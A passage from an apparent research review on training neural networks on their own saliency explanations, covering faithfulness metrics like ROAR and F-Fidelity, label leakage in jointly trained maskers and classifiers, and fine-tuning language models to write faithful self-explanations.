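Gupta and colleagues took a picture to which the network gave a probability of at least 99% for "bird" and at most 0.001% for "frog". They then searched for a mask to support each label. With the "bird" mask, the network gave "bird" an average probability of 90%, so the mask was nearly complete. But with the "frog" mask, it gave "frog" an average of 71%. Anyone shown only the "frog" mask could wrongly conclude that the network had classified the original picture as a frog.

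Sufficiency and the KL term both test only completeness. An explanation loop could improve both even if its saliency method could still "explain" almost any answer. A test of soundness would compute saliency maps for classes to which the network assigns low probability and check that the maps do not support those classes.

### Why deletion means something different after training

Ordinary networks have never seen images with holes or reviews with missing words, so their output may change because the input looks strange, regardless of what was removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained on such images reached 63.53%.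 Removing the pixels therefore lowered the achievable accuracy by about 13 points, and the ordinary network lost most of the other 63 points because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

Training on masked inputs changes how the network responds to missing words. Sufficiency can improve simply because the network has learned to handle gaps. The effect on comprehensiveness is harder to predict. When training hides the words ranked least important, the network learns to handle reviews without those words, but it is never trained on reviews without the highest-ranked words, which are what comprehensiveness tests.

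In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) wanted to claim that their method, which trains language models on masked text, makes explanations more faithful. But they declined to measure faithfulness on ordinarily trained models for comparison, because they considered the measurement invalid for a model that has not learned to handle masks. By that standard, the before-and-after scores for saliency guided training are not comparable either.

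Ismail and colleagues recognised part of the problem. On images, they ran a deletion test only on handwritten digits, where black is a natural filling because most of the picture is already black. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster. For gradient maps, the area was 3,360 after ordinary training, 2,259 after fine-tuning an ordinary network with the guided loss, and 1,818 after saliency guided training. This is a stronger result than the text scores because black pixels are normal in these images. Their reason for limiting the test to digits also counts against their text experiments, since a review has no equivalent of a black background.

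### The explanation scores in ALIGN's experiments

Hong and colleagues compared ALIGN with saliency guided training on eight photographic datasets. The comparison provides a partial check because they also measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using Grad-CAM maps. The scores below are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: ordinary | Saliency guided | ALIGN | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | Saliency guided | ALIGN |
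|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 17.18 | 17.72 | 15.08 | 15.64 | 18.55 | 16.66 |
| LabelMe | 1.22 | 26.43 | 1.00 | 15.21 | 12.85 | 13.32 |
| Caltech101 | 33.71 | 22.39 | 4.71 | 2.22 | 2.28 | 2.81 |
| SUN09 | 29.42 | 32.87 | 20.75 | 11.20 | 12.36 | 12.54 |
| Location 38 | 13.78 | 13.97 | 19.75 | 35.59 | 29.51 | 51.66 |
| Location 43 | 13.93 | 12.07 | 8.20 | 43.62 | 39.43 | 44.33 |
| Location 46 | 14.03 | 17.37 | 13.94 | 35.74 | 35.36 | 40.54 |
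| Location 100 | 19.12 | 16.38 | 16.28 | 36.92 | 29.64 | 42.88 |

Saliency guided training improved sufficiency on only three of the eight datasets and comprehensiveness on only three. On average, both scores were about two points worse than after ordinary training. The method trains the gradients of individual pixels, while the test used Grad-CAM, which works on coarse regions, so improvements in one kind of map may not carry over to the other. Another possible reason, as with accuracy, is that Hong and colleagues hid an unsuitable number of pixels.

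Mixup, which trains on blended images and uses no explanations, did better than saliency guided training by this count. It improved each score on five datasets, and on VOC2007 it had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of all seven methods. Ordinary changes to the training data can evidently affect these scores as much as training on explanations does.

ALIGN improved each score on seven of the eight datasets. But its masker trains on nearly the same quantities. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the probability on the full image:

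$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = f(R \text{ only}) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$

The right-hand side is $d(x)$. The masker's loss pushes this quantity towards 1, with the mask in place of $R$, and ALIGN then pulls the classifier's Grad-CAM map towards that mask. The method should therefore score well on the two measures if it works as designed, so an independent measure would be more convincing. Familiarity with masks is less of a concern for ALIGN, because its classifier's own loss uses only full images.

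The sufficiency scores also vary widely. On LabelMe, two networks with accuracies within about one point scored 1.22 and 26.43. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of such a gap would remain after retraining.

### The case for changing the model

A defender of these methods can reply that training the network to pass the test is the goal. Suppose a linear model gives a review a score of 6, with 3 coming from one word and 0.3 from each of ten others. Highlighting the one word accounts for only half of the score. If training shrinks the ten small contributions to 0.03 each, the same highlight accounts for 91% of the new score, so it is a more accurate account of the changed model.

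*Discriminative Feature Attributions* makes a general version of this argument. It traces unfaithful explanations to the model, whose output changes when someone erases unimportant "distractor" features. Its proposed remedy, distractor erasure tuning, adapts an existing model until erasing those features no longer changes its output, so that ordinary saliency methods can describe the model faithfully.

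I find no flaw in the logic, provided the network really does ignore the hidden features.

A map that gives those features a score of zero is then correct. But this only means that the explanation matches the new network, and an explanation can equally match a network that relies on the word "Posting" in a message header. Confirming the match also requires a test that the training did not optimize for.

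### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues designed such a test, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means that the map found more of the useful pixels.

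The new network has trained on images with the same kind of holes, so unfamiliarity with them no longer explains a fall in accuracy. In a small example with 16 features, 4 of them informative, Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the test had removed all 12 uninformative features.

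On three large image datasets, gradients and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion. Squaring the scores, so that large negative values also counted as important, made them slightly better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of the map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Loops that choose their masks by raw gradients may therefore start from a ranking that is little better than chance on photographs.

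ROAR also has weaknesses, some of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. It tests a new network, which may use different features from the one that produced the maps. If two features carry the same information and the map highlights only one, the new network can use the other, and accuracy will not fall even if the map was right. Ismail and colleagues regarded the results of filling removed pixels with black as correct for ordinary digit networks, and found that ROAR and filling with the average pixel value both gave different results.

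A more basic objection is that a map can score better on ROAR while containing less information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved this with an example of two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. One map correctly marks the coin that the model treats as important, which is equally likely to be either. Deleting that coin removes the information about the label half the time. A second map always marks the first coin, so it contains no information about the model. ROAR still ranks it higher, because deleting the first coin always removes the information about the label.

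The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it cannot add information about either, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults. Smooth maps produce large, solid holes, which remove more information than scattered holes of the same total area. On photographs of birds, a new network reached 71% accuracy with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% with one random rectangle of the same area removed.

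Training methods often change how smooth or concentrated maps are, so they can change these scores without making the maps more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training, whose loss doesn't use explanations, raised the ROAD score of integrated gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. On pictures of clothing, the score fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31.

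### Making masks familiar without using explanations

A researcher can train a network once to handle any mask, instead of retraining it for each explanation. Madsen and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify texts. They left half of every training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hid that share of the words at random. The masks did not come from an explanation, so the training did not favour any saliency method.

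This training did not reduce accuracy across 16 datasets, although it could take about twice as many epochs. On fully masked text, ordinary models did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer, while the new models matched it. Madsen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The masked test texts consistently passed a statistical test for familiarity only after the new training. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it does not prove that inputs are familiar.

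The test masks an explanation's highest-ranked words in steps, recomputing the ranking each time, and compares the fall in performance with the fall from masking random words. The score is the area between the two performance curves. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, gradients scored 12.2, integrated gradients 13.7, and a method that masks one word at a time and records the change 16.6. On the synthetic dataset bAbI-2, all three scored between 28.5 and 29.1. The versions tested here ignore the direction of each word's effect. Methods that account for direction can score much higher, partly because masking the words they rank highest can push the model into the opposite answer.

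The result gives some support for changing the model, because masking one word at a time is a sensible way to explain a model that can handle masked input. But the training used random masks, so an explanation loop would have to outperform random masking to show that choosing masks from explanations adds something. X-SHIELD's comparison with random hiding came closest to such a test, and its results were mixed.

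*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to models that are already trained. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly masked features, up to a fixed share of the features. The test then removes a random part of the highlighted features and never exceeds that share, so the copy is not tested on more masking than it was trained on. The same copy works for every explanation method, so this takes less compute than ROAR and the explanations can't influence the fine-tuning.

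They also checked the tests themselves by taking maps from a saliency method, replacing increasing amounts of each map with noise, and seeing whether each test ranked the cleaner maps higher. In the table, 1 means that the test ranked the maps correctly when it removed important features, and −1 means that it reversed the order.

| Dataset and maps | Plain deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
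| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| TinyImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| TinyImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, noisier Grad-CAM maps scored better under both plain deletion and ROAR. A bias towards smooth maps would have had the opposite effect, so ROAR must have other faults too. The experiment depends on the original map being good, since noise cannot make a map that was already wrong much worse.

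Plain deletion did better in other settings. When the test kept the highlighted features instead of removing them, it ordered the image maps correctly every time. On text, with recurrent networks like those of Ismail and colleagues, it made almost no mistakes. It may therefore be a reasonable way to compare several explanations of one text classifier. Comparing one explanation method across two differently trained networks is a different task, which Zheng and colleagues did not test.

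Their method suggests a fairer way to test explanation loops. A researcher could train one network in the ordinary way, one with random masks and one with explanation masks, then fine-tune a copy of each on the same random masks. Each copy would need its own baseline score from random highlights. The fine-tuning might undo some of the loop's effect, but all three copies would have learned to handle random masking.

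### Planted features in time series

If researchers plant the informative features themselves, they don't need to interpret how a network responds when parts of its input are removed. Ismail and colleagues used ten synthetic datasets of grids, each grid with 50 time steps and 50 measurements per step. They added 1 to a known set of cells for one class and subtracted 1 from those cells for the other. They then scored six saliency methods by precision (how much of what a map highlights was planted) and recall (how much of what was planted the map highlights), giving more weight to cells that the map scores highly.

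They subtracted the score of a random ranking, calculated separately for each network. The text experiments lacked this control. The table gives the average result across the six methods and the number of methods that improved.

| Network | Precision above random | Methods improved | Recall above random | Methods improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | −0.098 → −0.088 | 3 of 6 | 0.032 → 0.068 | 5 of 6 |
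| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.150 → 0.205 | 6 of 6 | 0.143 → 0.174 | 6 of 6 |
| Convolutional | 0.196 → 0.242 | 6 of 6 | 0.158 → 0.187 | 5 of 6 |
| Transformer | 0.001 → −0.021 | 1 of 6 | 0.124 → 0.112 | 2 of 6 |

The improvement in the convolutional networks is the best evidence that saliency guided training can make explanations more faithful. Cells outside the planted set contain no information about the class, so a network with almost perfect accuracy is unlikely to use them much, and a map that highlights fewer of them is probably more faithful. Recall is harder to interpret. Some datasets had 900 planted cells per example, and a network could classify the example from a few of them. A faithful map would then leave most of the planted cells blank and have low recall.

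For Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, precision fell under five of the six methods. Recall fell under four, according to the averages Ismail and colleagues report, although they write that it improved. For the plain LSTM, precision stayed below that of a random ranking even after the training. The training did reduce the tendency of LSTMs' maps to miss informative features at early time steps. On three further synthetic datasets, the guided LSTM found the planted features wherever they occurred, while the ordinary one did better the later they came.

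All of these networks classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, so their accuracy did not indicate whether their maps were good. Madsen and colleagues caution that such findings may not hold for other models and tasks, since earlier work found that the faithfulness of a saliency method depends on both the model and the task.

The choice of how many cells to hide may also have favoured the guided networks. The number is meant to reflect how much of the input is irrelevant, but for both kinds of LSTM, Ismail and colleagues hid 60% of the cells when a small planted box stayed in the middle of the grid and only 5% when a box of the same size moved around. They presumably found these settings by trial and error. If they judged the trials by precision and recall, the guided networks had several chances to score well, while the ordinary networks had one.

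## When the mask itself gives away the answer

When one network draws the mask and another classifies what remains visible, training them jointly can lead the mask to encode the class. The masking network processes the whole input, so it can infer the class and signal it through which parts it leaves visible. The classifier can then learn to predict the class from the positions of those parts and ignore their content. Unlike entrenchment, this label leakage can lead the mask to highlight something with no connection to the label.

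### One visible feature per class

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a common training objective rewards such codes. In the systems they analysed, the masker and the classifier jointly maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x \text{ masked by } s) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the mask and the penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of visible features. Suppose that the input fully determines the class, and that there are $K$ classes and $D$ features. Lemma 1 states that if $K \le D$, the best possible system shows at most one feature per input.

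The proof is a counting argument. A code needs a different mask for each of the $K$ classes. One mask shows no features and $D$ masks show exactly one, so $D+1$ masks show at most one feature, which is enough for all the classes. The classifier can therefore assign a class to each mask and make no mistakes, and a system that shows more features incurs a higher penalty without predicting any better.

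In a simple example, images have three pixels, each black or white, and fall into three equally common classes: all black, all white and mixed. Proving that an image is all black or all white requires all three pixels, but two pixels of different colours prove that it is mixed. Masks that show enough evidence to prove the class therefore need to show 2.67 pixels on average, while masks that encode the class in their choice of pixel need to show only one.

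| Class | Pixels needed as evidence | Mask under the code |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 3 | Pixel 1 only |
| All white | 3 | Pixel 2 only |
| Mixed | 2 | Pixel 3 only |

Both systems classify every image correctly. At 0.1 per visible pixel, the average penalty is 0.27 for the evidence and 0.10 for the code. Hiding mixed images completely would lower the code's penalty to 0.07.

The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. But Jethani and colleagues found nearly the same behaviour in L2X, a published system that trains its masker and classifier together. When the masker could show the classifier only one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

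### Digits read from rectangles

Two years earlier, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, designed an experiment to expose this problem. Their masker is trained to pass on as little information about the image as possible while still letting the classifier predict the label. They used the digits 0 to 4 and added four solid rectangles to each image. Showing a solid rectangle passes on little information. The masker can show one of the four rectangles or none, which gives five possible masks, so each digit can have its own.

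The classifier reached about 99% accuracy on the masked images, although the masks showed the rectangles and often left out the digit entirely. Zhmoginov and colleagues then opened random rectangular patches in the masks. This revealed more of each image, but accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

Part of that fall may have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on such masks. Fine-tuning it on altered masks raised its accuracy on the worst digit, 2, to 70.3%. When Zhmoginov and colleagues altered the masks throughout training, accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit, and the masks mostly showed the digits' strokes. Unfamiliar masks therefore explain much of the original fall, but the gap that remained after fine-tuning suggests that the first masks left out evidence the classifier needed.

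### The same failure in text

Natural language processing researchers had already encountered this problem in systems where a masker selects a few words, called a rationale, and a classifier reads only those. Yu, Chang and colleagues called it degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). In their simplest example, the masker selects the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives an example in which the masker selects a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

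Yu and colleagues found a less obvious case in reviews of the appearance of beers. The masker tended to select colour words. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the masker could use some colours to signal a good review and others a bad one. A classifier that read only the selected words was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for one that read the full text. The evidence suggests that the masker used colours as a code but doesn't prove it, because drinkers may really prefer some colours.

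A stronger test is to run a separate classifier on the words the masker leaves out. If the selected words contain the evidence, this classifier should do badly. Yu and colleagues ran this test on a balanced set of beer reviews. Accuracy on the full text was 87.1%, and the masker could select about eight words. They also tried giving the masker the label another classifier had predicted from the full text.

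| System | Accuracy on selected words | Accuracy on remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Masker | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Masker with the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Masker with the predicted label, plus a penalty | 85.3 | 73.6 |

When the masker was given the predicted label, the words it selected supported almost the same accuracy as the full text. But the unselected text retained more evidence for the label than it did after a random selection, so the selected words must have worked largely as a code for the label.

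One remedy is the penalty in the last row, which raises the masker's loss when a third network can predict the label from the words the masker leaves out. The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and made the masker include much more of the evidence. On longer reviews, the share of selected words that matched human annotations rose from 68% to 86%. But the penalty only discourages leaving evidence out, so the masker can select real evidence and still encode the label in its choice of words.

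Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the masker's selection can create a correlation that the data do not contain. Full stops are equally common in good and bad reviews, but if the masker selects them mainly from good ones, a selected full stop predicts a good review. The classifier learns this, its feedback rewards the masker for selecting more full stops from good reviews, and the correlation grows.

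Their first experiment supports this less strongly than they suggest. They trained a masker to select about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A classifier trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a classifier trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same selections. The selections therefore contained little ordinary evidence. But the first classifier did poorly on new reviews, as it would if it had memorised the training examples.

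Liu and colleagues' more informative remedy adds an attacker, a network that searches a review for words that make the classifier predict the wrong class. From a negative review, it might select a full stop that the classifier treats as a sign of a positive one. They then train the classifier to give all classes equal probability when given such words. This improved agreement with human annotations in all nine beer-review settings, by up to 9.0 points out of 100. However, they used a single random seed, and agreement with annotators measures plausibility.

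The attacker can also select real evidence, such as a complaint in a mostly favourable review. The classifier is then trained to be unsure about words that do matter. Liu and colleagues show that if favourable words are at least as common in good reviews as in bad ones, the classifier should still give those words a probability of 0.75 or more.

### Leaks that do not involve the label

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave a general definition of the problem. A masker leaks nothing if and only if

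$$P(\text{mask} \mid \text{visible values}) = P(\text{mask} \mid \text{all values}, \text{label})$$

The probability of choosing a mask must depend only on the features that the mask shows. The code for three-pixel images breaks this rule. It shows pixel 1 alone if the other two are also black, but never if one of them is white.

The definition also covers feature leakage, where the mask reveals the values of hidden features. Suppose a masker shows pixels 1 and 2 of a mixed image if they differ, and pixels 1 and 3 otherwise. Either pair proves that the image is mixed, so the choice of pair adds no information about the label. But when the masker shows pixels 1 and 3, the explanation presents pixel 2 as unused even though the choice depended on it, and anyone who sees the pair can infer that pixel 2 has the same colour as pixel 1.

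Oosterhuis and colleagues built a task with ten binary features to measure leakage, and computed the best accuracy that a leak-free masker can reach for any number of visible features. Four existing systems exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. One of them, TabNet, predicted every label correctly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, then showed that label leakage can occur whenever the outcome depends on a feature only through the range its value falls in, even with many classes or none. Suppose a café sells ice cream only at 25°C or above. A masker can hide the temperature on every warm day by replacing it with 0, and the classifier can treat 0 as "warm". The prediction stays correct, but on warm days the explanation omits the only feature that matters.

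They prove that a system with such a mask scores better on the training objective than one that always shows the feature. The masker can hide the feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range. Training may not find the code, so the theorem only establishes what the masker could do.

In experiments by Ellinson and colleagues, the sign of one feature determined which of ten others affected the label. Under the theorem, a masker could hide that feature half the time, and the trained systems came close to doing so. L2X marked it as important in about 58% of cases, and INVASE, another jointly trained system, in about 51%. INVASE otherwise worked well. When the researchers corrected this one error by hand, the share of relevant features it found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

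### Explanations of a single class

A saliency map can leak the label without a second network. Grad-CAM, LIME and integrated gradients all explain one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved that if the chosen class is the true label, the highlighted features can predict the label better than the complete input.

This happens because the map gives low scores to features that count against the chosen class, so a mask built from it hides them. In an example from the paper, a patient appears to have a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on discharge notes that include the phrase "denies chest pain". Hiding the word "denies" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

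The researchers tested seven such methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge notes. When explaining the true label, many of the methods ranked features so that the top few gave better predictions than all of them together. This mostly did not happen with methods that considered every class at once.

Explaining the predicted class is safer because the prediction comes from the input alone, so the map cannot leak the true label on average. But the map can hide the evidence against the prediction and make the model seem more certain than it is. Explanations that considered every class did better on average on two of the three datasets and worse on the discharge notes.

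### What the remedies cost

Zhmoginov and colleagues randomly altered the masks, a simple change that made their masks much better. Random changes make a code less reliable, but the masker is still rewarded for using one. It could still use signals that survive the changes, such as large patches in opposite corners.

Jethani and colleagues used a more direct method to prevent the classifier from learning the masker's code. In their system, REAL-X, the classifier trains only on inputs in which each feature is independently hidden with probability one half. The masker then trains to choose features from which this classifier can predict the label. To check the result, they trained an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks in the same way. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten digits. The control, BASE-X, optimises its masks as REAL-X does but trains the masker and classifier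 together.

| System | Its own classifier | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence for separate training. The evaluation is somewhat biased towards REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its masks against the same kind of classifier as the evaluator, so the training target and the test overlap again. But two radiologists also preferred REAL-X's masks. They ranked four systems on 50 chest X-rays without knowing which was which, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X.

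An evaluator must not be trained on the masks it scores, because it can then learn how they encode the answer and give a leaking mask a good score. The ROAR test carries this risk because it retrains the network on masked inputs.

Training on random masks is demanding because even 11 features allow 2,048 masks. In a test with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for every mask. Compared with those models, EVAL-X scored every system slightly too low but ranked them in nearly the same order. Digits are harder because tossing a coin for each of 784 pixels leaves about 392 visible, and rarely fewer than 350, so the evaluator never trains on anything like L2X's single pixel. One pixel cannot identify a digit reliably, so the verdict on L2X holds, but the exact scores are less certain. Madsen and colleagues avoided this problem in text by also choosing the share of hidden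 words at random.

REAL-X has other drawbacks. On one synthetic dataset, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X took 76 seconds to run on synthetic data, compared with 5 seconds for their own method and more than an hour for INVASE. On the discharge notes, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath could not get REAL-X to train successfully with any of the five settings they tried.

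Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. Both can be right because they define leakage differently. The REAL-X classifier cannot learn a code, but its masker still receives the whole input and can hide evidence selectively. In the three-pixel example, a classifier trained on random masks gives "all black" a probability of two thirds when given one black pixel. The masker can show a single pixel whenever all three match, and two different pixels otherwise. The classifier then gets every image right from an average of 1.33 pixels, half the number needed to determine the label from the pixel values alone.

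Hide&Seek keeps joint training but fills hidden features with random values drawn from the data instead of a fixed value such as 0, which makes it hard for the classifier to recognise which features the masker hid. In the experiments with 11 features, the masker correctly showed the deciding feature in 100% of cases in the median run.

Ellinson and colleagues also state that leakage is impossible if the random values fit the visible features perfectly. This holds only if the masker selects what to hide without using the input. Suppose one coin determines the class and a second coin is irrelevant. The masker always redraws the first coin. It keeps the second if the two match and redraws it otherwise. The second coin now matches the class 75% of the time instead of 50%. The penalty on visible features discourages this way of leaking the class here, since showing the first coin always gives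 the right answer, but does not rule it out.

Only the method of Oosterhuis and colleagues comes with a proof that the mask doesn't leak the answer. Their masker reveals features step by step and bases each decision only on what it has already revealed. The first choice must therefore be the same for every input, which is awkward for photographs, where the object can be anywhere. Each step also requires another run of the masker, so the researchers revealed pictures of clothing in patches of nine pixels to limit the number of steps.

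They conjecture that if all combinations of feature values are possible, every leak-free masker can work step by step in this way. The three-pixel images are a counterexample. A masker can show all the pixels of an all-black or all-white image and, in a mixed image, one of the two pairs of differently coloured pixels, chosen at random. Each pair it shows is then equally likely whether the hidden pixel is black or white, so nothing leaks, and the masks show 2.67 pixels on average. A step-by-step masker needs 2.78 to classify every image correctly, because the first two pixels it reveals in a mixed image sometimes match. Its guarantee therefore requires showing more features than leak-free masking does.

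### Which loops are exposed

ALIGN scores its masker by the responses of the classifier that the masks then guide, so the two networks could in principle learn to pass the answer through the mask. But the classifier trains and makes predictions only on full images, so it never learns to infer the answer from a mask, and a mask that gives away the answer cannot directly inflate its test accuracy.

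The greater risk for ALIGN is a mask whose shape happens to trigger the correct prediction. Gupta and colleagues found a mask that made a network classify a picture of a bird as a frog, and ALIGN rewards its masker for finding masks that raise the probability of the correct class. If the masker found such a mask, the alignment term would pull the classifier's heat map towards the misleading shape. Researchers could check for this with an evaluator trained on random masks.

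A gradient mask has no parameters of its own, but it depends on the network's weights and usually on the predicted or correct class. In saliency guided training, one network both produces the masks and learns from the masked inputs. That network could learn to recognise a class from which features are missing, especially in text, where repeated words show where the gaps are. This would improve sufficiency without making the explanation more faithful. However, gradient descent cannot directly adjust which features are masked, so it cannot encode the class in the mask as directly as it can with a trained masker.

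MaskTune blackens the features that supported the predicted class, so a hole cut around a digit can have the shape of the digit. A network that learned to classify digits by the shape of the holes would fail on ordinary test images, which have none. MaskTune's high accuracy on digits without squares shows that this did not happen in that experiment. X-SHIELD is probably less exposed to this problem, because it ranks large squares by their effect on all classes together.

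Learning by Self-Explaining is the loop most vulnerable to this problem, because it trains the learner to produce maps from which the critic can more easily read the correct class. This setup nearly meets the conditions of Lemma 1, except that the map comes from the learner's gradients instead of a separate masker. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that the method's chest X-ray maps revealed the class far more reliably than the learner could predict it.

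## Language models trained on explanations of their own predictions

A language model can explain its predictions in words, so a training loop can use text where an image loop uses a mask. Researchers use the model's behaviour to work out an accurate explanation, then train the model to write it. Some training loops for text classifiers still use masks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes one in which the classifier learns only from unaltered text. A written explanation doesn't hide any of the input, so training on it doesn't directly reward the model for relying more heavily on the feature it names. But the same weights produce the prediction and the explanation, so training one can change the other.

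### Naming the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used two versions of the Tulu-2 model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: judging whether a social media post was positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence implied another, and sorting news headlines into four topics. For each text $x$, the program redacted one word at a time and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$:

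$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ redacted})$$

This score measures comprehensiveness for a single word. The word with the highest score became the training target, in three styles. The model names the word in the attribution style, copies out the text with that word blanked in the redaction style, and edits one word so that its own prediction should change in the counterfactual style.

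Doi and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and style on about 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to limit forgetting. The loss covered only the explanation, not the prediction. To test an explanation, they edited the text as the explanation indicated and gave it back to the model in a new session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the prediction changed. The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations and the task accuracy before and after training.

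| Style and task | 7B: faithful | 13B: faithful | 7B: accuracy | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, posts | 12.0 → 30.0 | 14.0 → 25.5 | 73.7 → 80.4 | 71.2 → 78.8 |
| Attribution, implication | 19.9 → 45.7 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 76.0 → 68.5 | 81.4 → 65.3 |
| Attribution, headlines | 24.8 → 19.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 | 75.0 → 53.2 | 81.5 → 59.7 |
| Redaction, posts | 10.2 → 27.1 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 73.7 → 78.0 | 71.2 → 77.3 |
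| Redaction, implication | 24.4 → 35.5 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 76.0 → 70.6 | 81.4 → 70.3 |
| Redaction, headlines | 23.7 → 32.3 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 81.5 → 80.7 |
| Counterfactual, posts | 17.3 → 24.1 | 30.3 → 59.5 | 73.7 → 70.0 | 71.2 → 79.5 |
| Counterfactual, implication | 7.6 → 17.0 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 76.0 → 74.0 | 81.4 → 69.8 |
| Counterfactual, headlines | 8.7 → 24.9 | 4.9 → 41.7 | 75.0 → 63.4 | 81.5 → 81.8 |

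Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 cases, though Doi and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They scored only explanations that followed the instructions. The attribution results are the easiest to trust because at least 84% of attributions followed the instructions even before training, far more than in the other two styles. The smaller model produced only 529 valid counterfactuals for about 5,000 posts before training and 4,215 afterwards, so its counterfactual scores before and after training come from very different sets of posts.

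Accuracy fell in 12 of 18 cases, and by 4.5 points on average over all 18, although the paper reports no significant drop. With attribution training on headlines, accuracy fell by 21.8 points for both models.

This also makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. A model that has become less sure of its predictions will change them more readily, whichever word is removed. Doi and colleagues trained control models on the correct labels, which raised faithfulness in only 6 of 18 cases and by at most 3.8 points. But training on labels probably makes a model more confident, which would lower the score. A better control would measure how often removing a random word changes the prediction, before and after training.

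### The one-word limit

The hypothetical classifier still leaned towards rating "Superb cast, wonderful script" as positive with both "superb" and "wonderful" removed. Removing only one word would not reverse that prediction, so this test would mark any one-word attribution as unfaithful, including the best one.

The training targets show how often removing a single word reverses a prediction. With two classes, if removing any one word reverses the prediction, removing the most influential word does too, so the reversal rate for that word is the upper limit. On a sample of posts, this limit was only 34.2% for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. After training, the models' own attributions reached 30.0% and 25.5%, most of the way to the limit.

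Doi and colleagues also let the trained models name as many words as they liked. On posts, the share of faithful attributions rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the smaller model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the larger. Because removing more words makes a reversal more likely, they compared explanations of equal length and found that only attributions improved consistently.

Attribution also carried over best to new tasks. After training on posts, the larger model's score rose by 7.2 points on implication and 4.4 on headlines. Training in one style often improved faithfulness in another, but some of these results come from very few examples. The larger model produced only 175 valid redactions out of 5,000 after learning to name words in posts, and only one after learning to name words in headlines.

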